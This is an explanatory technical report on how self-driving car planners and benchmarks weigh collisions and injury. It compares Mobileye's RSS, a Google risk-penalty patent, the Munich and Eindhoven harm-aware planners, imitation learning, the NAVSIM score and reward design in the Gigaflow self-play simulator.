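When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed RSS, they noted that no standard covered whether an automated car makes safe driving decisions, as opposed to whether its electronics work properly. Other engineers have since used the model as a basis for research and tools. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites a C++ library for RSS, presented as a step towards standardisation, and extensions for handling risk and uncertain perception. This work doesn't establish which cars on public roads enforce the rules, or with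 what parameters.

### Google's penalty for hitting a pedestrian

Google patented a method that assigns penalties to collisions. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014) describes a car that sometimes moves in order to see better. In its example, the car has stopped in the right-hand lane behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car could pull into the left-hand lane for a clearer view, but the software has to decide whether that view justifies the risk of moving.

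The software first values knowing the state of the light at 100 points. The car has a 60 per cent chance of reading the light correctly from where it is and a 90 per cent chance from the other lane, so the move would gain 30 points. The software then lists what could go wrong and multiplies each event's probability by its "risk magnitude", which represents its severity, to get a penalty.

| Event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
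|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
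| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 0% or 100% | 0 or 50 |

If no right turn is planned, the penalties add up to 8. Subtracting them from the 30 points of information leaves a score of 22, which is above the example threshold of 10, so the car changes lane. If a right turn is planned, the penalties add up to 58 and the car stays in its lane.

The possible collision with a pedestrian adds 1 point to the total, the same as the possible loss of some camera information. Hitting a pedestrian is rated 10,000 times as bad as losing the information, but the loss is 10,000 times as likely, so the penalties are equal. One collision with a pedestrian is also rated as bad as five with oncoming vehicles, or as 2,000 missed turns.

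The decision depends heavily on a very small probability. The other penalties total 7, so the score is

$$30-7-100{,}000\,p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of hitting a pedestrian. The score falls to the threshold of 10 when $p$ reaches 0.013 per cent, and from that point the car stays in its lane. With a threshold of zero, the decision would change at 0.023 per cent.

Elsewhere in the patent, Teller and Lombrozo put the chance of hitting a pedestrian much higher, at 0.1 per cent in the lane next to the kerb and 0.07 per cent in the lane nearest the middle of the road. Using 0.07 per cent in the table would raise the pedestrian penalty from 1 to 70, and the car would stay next to the kerb, even though staying there would be more dangerous for pedestrians. Teller and Lombrozo also allow the software to count only the change in risk between the two lanes, and the move would then score at least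 53 points. The same probabilities can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the engineers count the danger of staying next to the kerb.

### Why the penalty is not an injury estimate

Google's table comes closer to weighing injury than RSS does, because it contains a number that Teller and Lombrozo explicitly connect with severity, and one row concerns a person outside the car and can change the decision. But the table doesn't include impact speed, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100,000 points whether the car is creeping past the truck or travelling at 50 km/h. The penalties rank hitting a pedestrian as worse than hitting a car, but they can't rank two collisions with pedestrians by how badly they would hurt someone.

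The magnitudes also reflect concerns other than injury. Teller and Lombrozo suggest that an accident with a police car or ambulance may deserve a higher magnitude than one with another vehicle, and they list annoyed passengers among the possible bad events. A magnitude measures how undesirable an event is, not its probability of serious injury or its grade on an injury scale, so researchers couldn't compare 100,000 with hospital records.

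A designer could fix part of this within the patented method by replacing the single pedestrian row with separate rows for different impact speeds and basing their magnitudes on crash data. Teller and Lombrozo's general description would allow this, although their example doesn't do it.

The patent also does not show what Google's cars did. Teller and Lombrozo state that the details of the example are only illustrative, and the legal claims cover the general method without fixing any of the numbers. The method deals only with actions that improve the car's information, such as changing lane or turning a camera. Even if Google used it, a different part of the software may have decided when to brake for a person. No public document links the risk magnitudes to the "damage score" in Waymo's 2024 recall report, although Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project.

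### A constraint or a price

If Google's car had to follow RSS, it could change lanes only if it kept a safe distance from everyone the rules cover. No amount of information about the traffic light would make up for a gap that was too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit the planner to commands that satisfy the safety rules, then choose among those commands using a separate reward based on such things as desired speed, route and comfort. The main reason to think that a constraint protects people better than a penalty is that a pedestrian's safety isn't weighed against the car's other goals, so engineers can't weaken that protection by accident when they raise the value of a clear view or a faster journey.

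Penalising injuries can also lead to more collisions, since a planner that minimises risk may choose a path with a high chance of a mild collision over one with a low chance of a severe collision. A distance rule would exclude both paths if a safe one existed.

Google's penalties also depend on probabilities that are difficult to check. The table assumes that the car would hit a pedestrian in one out of 100,000 such lane changes. Even if that figure were exactly right, a test of 100,000 lane changes would have a 37 per cent chance of producing no such collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version of this result and use it to argue against judging safety by distance driven. To show that a car causes a fatal accident no more than once in a billion hours, a company would need roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after every change to the planning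 software. An RSS check instead relies mainly on distances and speeds, which sensors can measure directly. After a crash, investigators could also use the recorded values to check whether the car had kept the required distance.

These are good reasons to use a constraint, but someone must still judge how much danger is acceptable. If RSS assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, every driver would have to treat moving traffic as if it were standing still, and normal driving would be impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of parameters as a trade-off. Whoever picks a realistic value for braking accepts that a few collisions will happen when someone brakes harder than assumed. Like a numerical penalty for collisions, this choice gives up some safety for better traffic flow, but a regulator makes it once and in public.

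Link, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *MC-Risk* that formal safety methods, including RSS, can be too conservative or require too much computation. Computation is less of a problem for RSS than for most of these methods, because the car works out its response to each road user separately and then obeys the strictest limit. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

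The bigger weakness of a constraint is that it doesn't help the software choose once a collision is unavoidable, or when two paths are both permitted but one would have worse consequences if the assumptions failed. Those choices require some measure of severity. A planner can use both approaches, as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues does with its limit on risk and its separate risk score. The arguments for a constraint are therefore reasons not to rely on penalties alone, but they aren't reasons to ignore injury in decisions the constraint doesn't settle.

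### Flat costs and risk fields in research planners

Planning software built for research also assigns penalties to collisions without estimating injury. QuAD, the Waabi planner, uses one weight for hitting anything, because its neural network doesn't output separate figures for pedestrians, motorcycles and trucks. A designer couldn't add a pedestrian penalty like Google's without changing that output.

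A flat penalty can still prevent collisions. When Biswas and colleagues removed the collision penalty in their safety-focused simulations, the share of runs with a collision rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 2 per cent. They tested the planner in situations such as merging and sudden braking on motorways, where the other road users are vehicles. A single penalty is easier to defend there than on a street where the car might hit a van or a child.

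Link and colleagues do distinguish between kinds of road user. Their MC-Risk method produces a risk field, a map seen from above that gives every point around the car a danger value. A planner can then look for a path through the low values. Each motor vehicle adds to the field according to the probability of its predicted paths, multiplied by a consequence term,

$$M=m_v\,T\,(\alpha v^{\beta}+\gamma),$$

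where $m_v$ is the vehicle's mass, $T$ depends on its type, $v$ is its speed, and the remaining values are adjustable. This rises with the severity of a possible crash, but the mass and speed are those of the other vehicle. A fast truck gets a high value, mostly because of what it could do to the automated car and the people inside.

Pedestrians and cyclists get a different formula. In simplified notation, each adds

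$$\frac{H}{(d_{\parallel}/\ell)^2+(d_{\perp}/w)^2+1}$$

to the field, where $d_{\parallel}$ and $d_{\perp}$ are distances from the person along and across their direction of movement. The lengths $\ell$ and $w$ increase with the person's speed, which spreads the danger over a larger area, and for someone who is moving the peak shifts forward. $H$ sets the height of the peak. Link and colleagues describe it only as scaling the overall strength. A designer could choose a high $H$ because people are fragile, but it would then work like Google's 100,000, as a fixed ranking. The peak is the same whether the automated car approaches at 10 km/h or 50, and whether it is a small hatchback or a heavy van.

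Link and colleagues used simulated crashes to test how well the MC-Risk field identifies the road user who is about to be in a collision. MC-Risk scored 68.6 per cent on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms, compared with 65.7 per cent for a simple rule that flags everyone within a fixed distance. It also recognised the danger much earlier than the rule did. When they replaced its separate formula for pedestrians and cyclists with the one for motor vehicles, its score fell to 61.4 per cent. The separate formula therefore helps a car identify vulnerable people, but the test doesn't measure how badly anyone would be hurt.

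They have not yet reported how a car drives when the field controls it. Their proposed planner would add up the field's values at the car's position over a series of equal time steps, along with penalties for strong or abrupt control inputs. A car that passes a pedestrian slowly spends more time steps near the person than one that passes quickly at the same distance, so its total is higher. The risk term alone would therefore favour the faster pass, which would cause the worse injury if the pedestrian stepped out. To correct this, the pedestrian's part of the field would have to depend on the speed of the approaching car.

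## The Munich and Eindhoven planners, which calculate harm

To estimate how badly a car would hurt someone, a planner needs the car's speed as well as the person's position. Some research planners use both, but only when the car can no longer avoid a crash. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* comes from a British group that has compared the injuries in such crashes since 2018. In its example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 10 metres from a rigid barrier and can either hit it or steer into two pedestrians. Braking only slows the car to about 17 m/s. The software estimates the pedestrians' injuries from the impact speed and the occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple. It then puts both on a common scale and steers onto the path with the lower score.

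In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, De Moura, Chatila and Evans use one method for normal driving and evaluate harm to the different road users only when the software detects a dilemma. They then compare three policies that represent different moral approaches. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) also start by assuming that someone will be hurt.

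Dilemmas of this kind are rare, and a car can do more to protect a pedestrian earlier, by slowing down or leaving more room. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) therefore calculates harm continuously, even when a collision is very unlikely.

### How the Munich planner estimates harm

In each cycle the planner generates many candidate paths for the car, and a neural network uses a map of the lanes and the recent movements of each road user and its neighbours to predict where that road user will be. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation on the same planner, explains how these predictions become collision probabilities. For every tenth of a second, the network gives an expected position and a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner places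 the car's outline where the candidate path would put the car at that moment. The collision probability is the part of the distribution inside the outline, adjusted for the other road user's length.

The planner then calculates how abruptly each party's velocity would change in the collision. For two road users A and B, it needs their speed relative to each other, $v_{\text{rel}}$, which it gets from

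$$v_{\text{rel}}^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2,$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their speeds and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. The change in A's velocity is then

$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses. The fraction follows from conservation of momentum if the two move on together after the impact, and it gives the lighter party the larger change.

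If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, it throws the pedestrian forward. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,800/1,875 of the relative speed, or 9.6 m/s. The car's velocity changes by 75/1,875 of the relative speed, or 0.4 m/s, which barely jolts the people inside.

A logistic function, which rises in an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1, turns the velocity change into a harm value:

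$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

The result is the probability of a serious injury (MAIS3+). Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{\text{area}}$ from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, who have a higher harm value at the same velocity change. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ accounts for which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, crashes into the driver's side looked worse than the same crashes into the passenger side, because someone always sits in the driver's seat. Geisslinger and colleagues made the model symmetrical to remove this bias.

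The preprint doesn't list the fitted coefficients, so the following table uses invented ones ($c_0=4$, $c_1=0.3$ and no area term) to show how the calculation works for the same car and pedestrian.

| Car's speed | Pedestrian's velocity change | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.8 m/s | 0.07 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 9.6 m/s | 0.25 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 14.4 m/s | 0.58 |

Google's patent assigned 100,000 points to hitting a pedestrian at any speed, but here the harm value rises about eightfold between 18 and 54 km/h. The car's mass matters much less, because any car is far heavier than a pedestrian. Doubling the car's mass to 3,600 kg would raise the middle value only from 0.25 to 0.26.

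The model is deliberately simple because the planner has to evaluate a vast number of possible collisions in every cycle. It doesn't describe how a pedestrian falls or what their head strikes, although the crash records reflect these effects on average. The software also can't determine how many people are in another car or where they sit. The curve never reaches zero, so even the gentlest contact gets a small harm value. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two road users with no relative speed don't collide.

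### A limit on risk

For each path and road user, the planner multiplies collision probability by harm value at every moment and takes the highest result as the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues use the maximum because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent. With the maximum, passing a pedestrian slowly also doesn't count as riskier just because it takes longer, whereas it would with the planner proposed for MC-Risk.

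The planner then compares the risk with a maximum acceptable value. Suppose the car has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian at each of the three speeds in the table. The risks are then about 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.0058. If the limit were 0.001, the car could pass only at 18 km/h, even though the collision probability is the same at all three speeds. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car behind a cyclist must stay there if overtaking would exceed the limit and staying behind would not.

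This is a constraint, like Mobileye's distance rule, but it depends on injury. It also needs a number, which neither the paper nor the dissertation derives from the algorithm. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice to public debate. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a starting point, but expect people to demand that automated cars be considerably safer.

When no path stays within the limit, the Munich planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises only its risk score. Just before an unavoidable collision, it should therefore behave differently from Uber's test car in Tempe, which slowed only gently. If the car will hit a pedestrian whatever it does, the collision probability is close to 1 on every path, and the paths differ mainly in harm. Hard braking lowers the impact speed and therefore the score, so the planner should brake hard without needing a special rule,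 unless braking creates a greater danger for someone else, such as a motorcyclist behind.

### Sharing risk among road users

Often several paths are within the limit but put different people at risk. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist can move towards the truck, which endangers its own occupants, or towards the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues score such choices with four terms, three of which measure how risk or harm falls on the $n$ road users, including the automated car.

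The Bayes term is the average risk:

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i.$$

The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users:

$$J_E=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The maximin term takes the highest harm value of any road user and ignores its probability:

$$J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is at least 1. It reduces the term, which would otherwise be much larger than the others because it contains no small probabilities. The planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. A fourth term then makes risk count for less when the people exposed to it are responsible for it.

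Geisslinger uses three invented choices between two options to show why he combines the principles. In each one, option A is best under one principle and option B is best under the other two.

| Option A | Option B | Principle that picks A |
|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 and the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Bayes |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1 and the other is safe | Equality |
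| One is certain to suffer harm 0.6 and the other harm 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Maximin |

Under the equality principle alone, two certain disasters would score better than one small, unequal risk. Combining it with the other principles prevents this, but only if the weights are sensible. For the simulations in their paper, Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the principles equally. Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey in which people answered nine questions of the kind shown in the table. He excluded anyone who had answered a question in less than two seconds, which left 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5 per cent for Bayes, 34.7 per cent for maximin and 11.7 per cent for equality. Some combination of the three principles reproduced all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers.

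These weights don't represent public opinion, because most of the survey's participants were men aged 20 to 30 and Germans were heavily over-represented. The survey also defined harm differently from the planner. Participants read that 0 meant no injury and 1 the greatest possible injury, so a harm of 0.6 was a certain, fairly bad injury. In the planner, 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance of a serious injury. Someone who would accept the certain injury to spare another person something worse might not accept the 60 per cent chance of a serious one.

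This difference is a particular problem for the maximin term, which is meant to consider how bad an outcome is separately from how likely it is. Because the planner's harm value is itself a probability, the term protects the person most likely to be seriously injured if hit, and does not account for whether that person would die.

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a comment on the Munich paper, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object that the paper takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, according to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Geisslinger's own examples show that the principles do conflict. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a weighted sum exists to settle conflicts, but it means that much of the moral argument depends on how the weights are chosen. The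 complaint about context has some force in the case of maximin. The principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to argue about the basic institutions of a society. Applying it to a decision that a car makes many times a minute needs a separate argument.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Hölzer (2025) reports in a review for *Enter Technico* that they think the public has to decide whom such cars should save. The Munich team agrees with them on that point and wants society to set the weights.

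### The discount for people judged responsible

The fourth term makes risk to a person count for less if that person is responsible for it. The preprint has a misprint here. Its formula subtracts $w_BJ_B$, which would cancel the Bayes term and remove average risk from the score, while its text describes subtracting a responsibility term. In Geisslinger's dissertation the formula is

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_iR_i,$$

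where $r_i$ runs from 0, for someone with no responsibility, up to but never reaching 1.

The preprint also omits the division by $n$, which matters more than the wrong letter. Suppose there are ten road users and one has a responsibility of 0.5. The Bayes term averages risk over all ten, so that person's risk enters it with a factor of 0.1. Subtracting half of the person's risk without dividing by ten would leave a factor of −0.4, and the planner could improve this part of its score by putting the person in more danger. With the division, the factor is 0.05. Geisslinger warns about this problem and uses the division and the limit on $r_i$ to prevent it.

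To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside the area a cyclist could legally reach, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. The planner also assigns responsibility to a driver who runs into the vehicle in front. Motor vehicles get a small amount of responsibility based on their mass, regardless of behaviour, because their weight and speed make traffic deadly. This favours pedestrians and cyclists.

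The Bayes term would probably give less weight to the risk to someone who crosses the road illegally, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe. With a responsibility of 0.5, it would allow up to two units of risk to that person to save one unit for someone who had obeyed the rules. At 0.9 the ratio would be ten to one. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the actual values to future research. The reduction doesn't affect the equality and maximin terms or the harm value itself, since crossing illegally doesn't change how badly a collision would injure someone.

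The best argument for the discount is fairness to other road users. If a pedestrian runs into the road and the car can only avoid them by swerving towards a cyclist, it seems unfair for the cyclist to bear as much of the danger as the person who caused it. Geisslinger and colleagues add that pedestrians may learn to step out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop, and that a discount could discourage this. This argument is weaker because pedestrians would have to know about a number in the car's software and care more about it than about the obvious danger of being hit.

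The formula also goes further than fairness between road users requires. Geisslinger says that responsibility should matter when the planner has to trade one person's risk against another's. But in ordinary driving the planner adds the risk score to its penalties for discomfort and lost time. Discounting a jaywalker's risk therefore makes the car less likely to slow down for them on an otherwise empty road, even though this makes nobody else safer. The limit on acceptable risk still applies, but below it the discount reduces the jaywalker's safety in return for a smoother or faster journey. A designer could avoid this by applying the discount only when it would make another person safer.

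The software also can't determine why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a careless pedestrian and one running from an attacker. A more common case is a child chasing a ball. Because the planner doesn't use age, a discount for stepping into the road illegally would apply to the child as it would to an adult. Leaving out age is meant to prevent discrimination, but most people would accept the child's age as an excuse here.

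Even so, the discount is milder than treating responsibility as all or nothing. Under Mobileye's rules, the car isn't responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out too late for it to stop. The Munich planner always gives the pedestrian's risk some weight, so that risk still counts in favor of braking.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. The "ethical" version used the Bayes, equality and maximin terms, the "selfish" version minimised only the automated car's risk, and the "standard" version ignored risk. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic. Experts built others by hand to be dangerous, so the results don't show how often crashes would happen on ordinary roads.

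Most risks in the simulations were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both versions that accounted for risk produced lower risks than the standard one for every group. The ethical and selfish versions produced similar risks for the automated car, but the ethical version produced much lower risks for other people, especially vulnerable road users. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because the same collision hurts them more.

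The simulated crashes were less conclusive. In the paper, the ethical and selfish versions caused similar total harm to other road users. Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with the survey weights. Over 2,000 scenarios, the ethical version caused 0.84 less total harm to everyone else than the selfish version, but 0.51 more to the automated car. Since a harm value is the probability of a serious injury, these totals are expected numbers of seriously injured road users. The ethical version therefore prevented a little less than one serious injury to others and added about half a serious injury in the automated car. A few crashes that happened to go differently could produce a change of that size, and Geisslinger and colleagues point to the small amount of accident data.

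Geisslinger also tested each principle alone. The Bayes version caused the least total harm, at 14.90, compared with 15.21 for the ethical version and about 15.54 (calculated from his figures) for the selfish one. The equality version harmed vulnerable road users less than the Bayes version, but shifted harm to the automated car. The maximin version, meant to protect whoever would be worst off, produced the highest risks for all groups. The likely reason is that it ignores probability, so it may accept a likely collision to make a very unlikely one less severe.

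These tests don't isolate the effect of the harm value. The standard version leaves out both collision probability and harm, so either omission could explain its poorer results. A version that used collision probability with the same harm value for every collision would separate the two, but none of the six that Geisslinger compared does this. But the formulas show that harm can change the car's path. If two paths have the same collision probabilities and differ only in impact speed, the one with the slower impact gets the better risk score.

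The simulations also don't test whether the harm values are right, because the software used the same harm model to choose the paths and to score the crashes. If the model underestimates injuries to cyclists, for example, the planner will give cyclists too little protection and the results will understate their injuries.

The collision probabilities are uncertain too. They account only for errors in predicting how others will move, not for errors in detecting people or controlling the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* used the same prediction network, found that it often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments ahead, and replaced it with a simpler method. An overconfident prediction can make the risk to a pedestrian look negligible even if the harm value is accurate.

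Other road users in the scenarios follow fixed paths and don't react to the automated car, so a driver behind may run into it at low speed where a real driver would have braked. The team also couldn't meaningfully test the responsibility term, because avoiding a collision is always up to the automated car if nobody else can react.

Geisslinger and colleagues published the code with instructions for repeating all 2,000 scenarios, which takes about 48 hours on suitable hardware. Outsiders can change the harm values and see what happens, which isn't possible with any company's planner described so far. In a 2023 press release, *Autonomous driving*, TUM announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. No results from such a test appear to have been published.

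### Whose risk the Eindhoven planner counts

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, released in February 2026 by researchers from Eindhoven University of Technology and two partner institutions, examines what happens when a planner counts risk to different people. Risk here means the expected severity of a collision. The team built a planner with three settings:

- The egoistic setting counts only the risk that other road users pose to the automated car.
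- The altruistic setting counts only the risk that the automated car poses to others.
- The collective setting takes the average of the two.

The team argues that the two risks can differ for two reasons. A collision can hurt one party more than the other, as when a car hits a cyclist. One party may also know less about what the other will do. For example, if an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors track the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver may not know the automated car is there. The planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about the automated car's next movements. Few good models of this exist yet, so the researchers set the uncertainty to low, moderate or high by hand.

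The researchers tested the planner in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recordings from a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, depending on the uncertainty level. The automated car's own risk cost rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective car waited for it to pass.

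The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the automated car at considerably more risk but didn't consistently make other road users much safer than the collective setting did. At least in these scenarios, a planner didn't have to ignore the risk to people in the car to protect others.

The percentages describe changes in the planner's own risk cost. The study doesn't report how many collisions occurred or how badly anyone would have been injured. Its severity measure is based on kinetic energy, and the researchers didn't fit it to injury records as the Munich team did. They describe the other road users in all three groups of simulated scenarios as vehicles and mention no pedestrians. The 22.3 per cent reduction is therefore no evidence that the planner would protect pedestrians, who are much more vulnerable in a collision than other drivers.

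Unequal severity may have had little effect on the results. The kinetic-energy formula behaved very differently from the other road user's perspective, so the researchers limited how much switching to that perspective affected speed. They expect a more suitable severity model to make the two risks differ more. The study mostly tests differences in what road users know about each other's movements.

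The researchers criticise the Munich planner for considering risk only from the automated car's perspective and for leaving out both kinds of inequality. They are wrong about severity, because the Munich equations calculate a separate velocity change for each party and use a different harm curve for people without a vehicle around them. In the collision between the car and the pedestrian, the car's velocity changed by 0.4 m/s and the pedestrian's by 9.6 m/s. With the invented coefficients above, the pedestrian's harm value was 0.25. The pedestrian's curve would give the car's occupants only 0.02, and the curve for people inside vehicles is lower.

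The criticism is correct about uncertainty. The Munich planner uses one collision probability for both parties, based on its own predictions, and doesn't estimate what another driver knows about the automated car. But a collision between two road users is a single event, so there is only one probability to estimate, even if the two would estimate it differently. A driver who can't see the automated car is more likely to pull out in front of it, and a better prediction would include that in the shared probability. The shared probability would still leave out how dangerous the situation seems to the other driver. The Eindhoven researchers care about this because they want cars to avoid manoeuvres that make other people feel unsafe. That is a good reason not to cut in from a blind spot, but how alarmed someone feels is not a measure of how badly they would be hurt.

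## Driving systems that learn from data

The Munich planner calculates harm because its designers wrote the formula into the software. Designers of a learned planner write much less of its behaviour by hand. They build a neural network that turns sensor readings, or a list of nearby objects, into a path or a control command. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its output scores well. The designers still choose the scoring rule. For several research systems the rule is public, so anyone can check whether it gives a worse score to a collision that would hurt someone more.

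### Copying human drivers

Imitation training starts with recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the network receives what the car's sensors measured and produces a path for the next few seconds. The training program compares this path with the one the human driver took. In its simplest form, the error is

$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-x_t^{*}\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the planned position at step $t$ and $x_t^{*}$ is the driver's position at the same step. Training makes this error as small as possible over the whole collection of recordings.

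The error measures only how far a path is from the one the driver took. Suppose a driver passed a pedestrian with 1.5 metres to spare. A path that leaves half a metre and a path that leaves 2.5 metres are both one metre off, so they get the same error, even though the first passes much closer to the pedestrian.

A network trained on recordings of human drivers can still learn their caution. If the drivers slow down whenever a child stands at the kerb, the network can reduce its error by slowing down there too. The recordings don't contain the drivers' reasons, which may have been concern for the child, fear of a fine or habit, but the network can copy the behaviour without them. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduces a widely used test for driving networks, similarly reports that all the networks it tested drove smoothly, and attributes this to imitation of human drivers. Caution around people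 is probably harder to learn, because every second of a recording shows smooth driving while close encounters with pedestrians are rare. Crashes are rarer still, so a network trained this way has almost no examples of a driver choosing the milder of two impacts.

A network can also avoid many collisions without any information about other people. One network in *NAVSIM* received only the car's speed, its acceleration and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It scored 93.0 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 97.4 to 97.9 for networks with cameras or lidar. Its overall score was much worse, at 65.6 compared with about 84. This network cannot represent a pedestrian's injury, because its inputs are the same whether or not a pedestrian is there. A good collision score is therefore weak evidence that a planner weighs injuries to other people.

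### How a benchmark counts a collision

Researchers compare learned planners on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of driving situations with a common scoring rule. The rule in *NAVSIM* is a faster version of the one in nuPlan, an older benchmark built on the same recordings. The software takes a planner's four-second path, simulates the car driving along it while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, and calculates

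$$\text{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

All five quantities run from 0 to 1. $EP$ is progress along the route, $TTC$ shows whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, and $C$ is comfort. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. $NC$ is the collision score:

- 1 if the car causes no collision;
- 0.5 if it hits a static object, such as a traffic cone;
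- 0 if it hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle.

The score ignores collisions that are not the car's fault, for example when someone runs into it while it is standing still.

Unlike QuAD's collision term, the score distinguishes a cardboard box from a child. But hitting a child gets the same 0 as scraping a van, and a collision at walking pace gets the same 0 as one at 50 km/h. Driving off the road without touching anyone also brings the total to 0.

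The half mark for static objects has the strange effect of favouring some paths that risk hitting a pedestrian over paths that hit a traffic cone. Suppose one path is certain to hit a cone, another has probability $p$ of hitting a pedestrian, and the two are otherwise equally good. The first path scores half as much as a clean run, and the second scores $1-p$ times as much on average. A planner that maximised the average score would take the second path as long as $p$ was below 50 per cent. In Google's patent, by contrast, even a tiny probability of hitting a pedestrian could change the decision.

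This matters because the score is used for more than grading finished planners. The rule-based planner that gave the score its name also uses it to choose between candidate paths. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) mentions a method that selects training examples because they score highly on a newer version of the benchmark. A planner trained on such examples learns to drive in the ways the benchmark rewards.

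The newer version doesn't add a grade for injury. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), it adds terms for traffic rules and comfort, and it waives a penalty when the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. *MORE* (2026), which reports results on the original version, still describes the softer penalty for static objects.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* compares two versions of the same network, DrivoR, trained in different ways. The version that learned by copying examples scored better on the hardest group of test situations, but it collided at an average of 5.27 m/s (19 km/h). The version that learned from simulated traffic collided at an average of 1.95 m/s (7 km/h). The score did not reflect how hard each version crashed, so the researchers had to measure collision speed separately. They conclude that the first version owed its advantage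 to a less safe driving style.

Other benchmarks weigh driving errors differently. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested one planner on three benchmarks. They point out that in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights.

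### Learning by reward in simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a planner, built at Apple, that learned through reinforcement learning rather than from human driving. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and shifts towards actions that score higher. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each simulated world, and the same network controls all of them, a method called self-play. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In later simulated tests, the network drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents.

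A reward can include the consequences of a crash, which a recording of careful driving can't show. The collision term in Gigaflow is

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|),$$

where $v$ is the road user's own speed in metres per second. The program draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 3 for each simulated road user, so that some drive recklessly and others carefully. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. For a careful driver with $\alpha=3$, a collision at 36 km/h costs 4 points, as much as reaching four goals earns.

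The speed term makes this penalty more sensitive to severity than the benchmark score, but it still measures injury poorly. A careful driver loses 3.5 points for a collision at 18 km/h and 4.5 points at 54 km/h, an increase of less than a third. The formula also uses the driver's own speed instead of the impact speed, so a car travelling at 54 km/h loses 4.5 points whether it hits a standing pedestrian or gently touches a car ahead travelling at 50 km/h.

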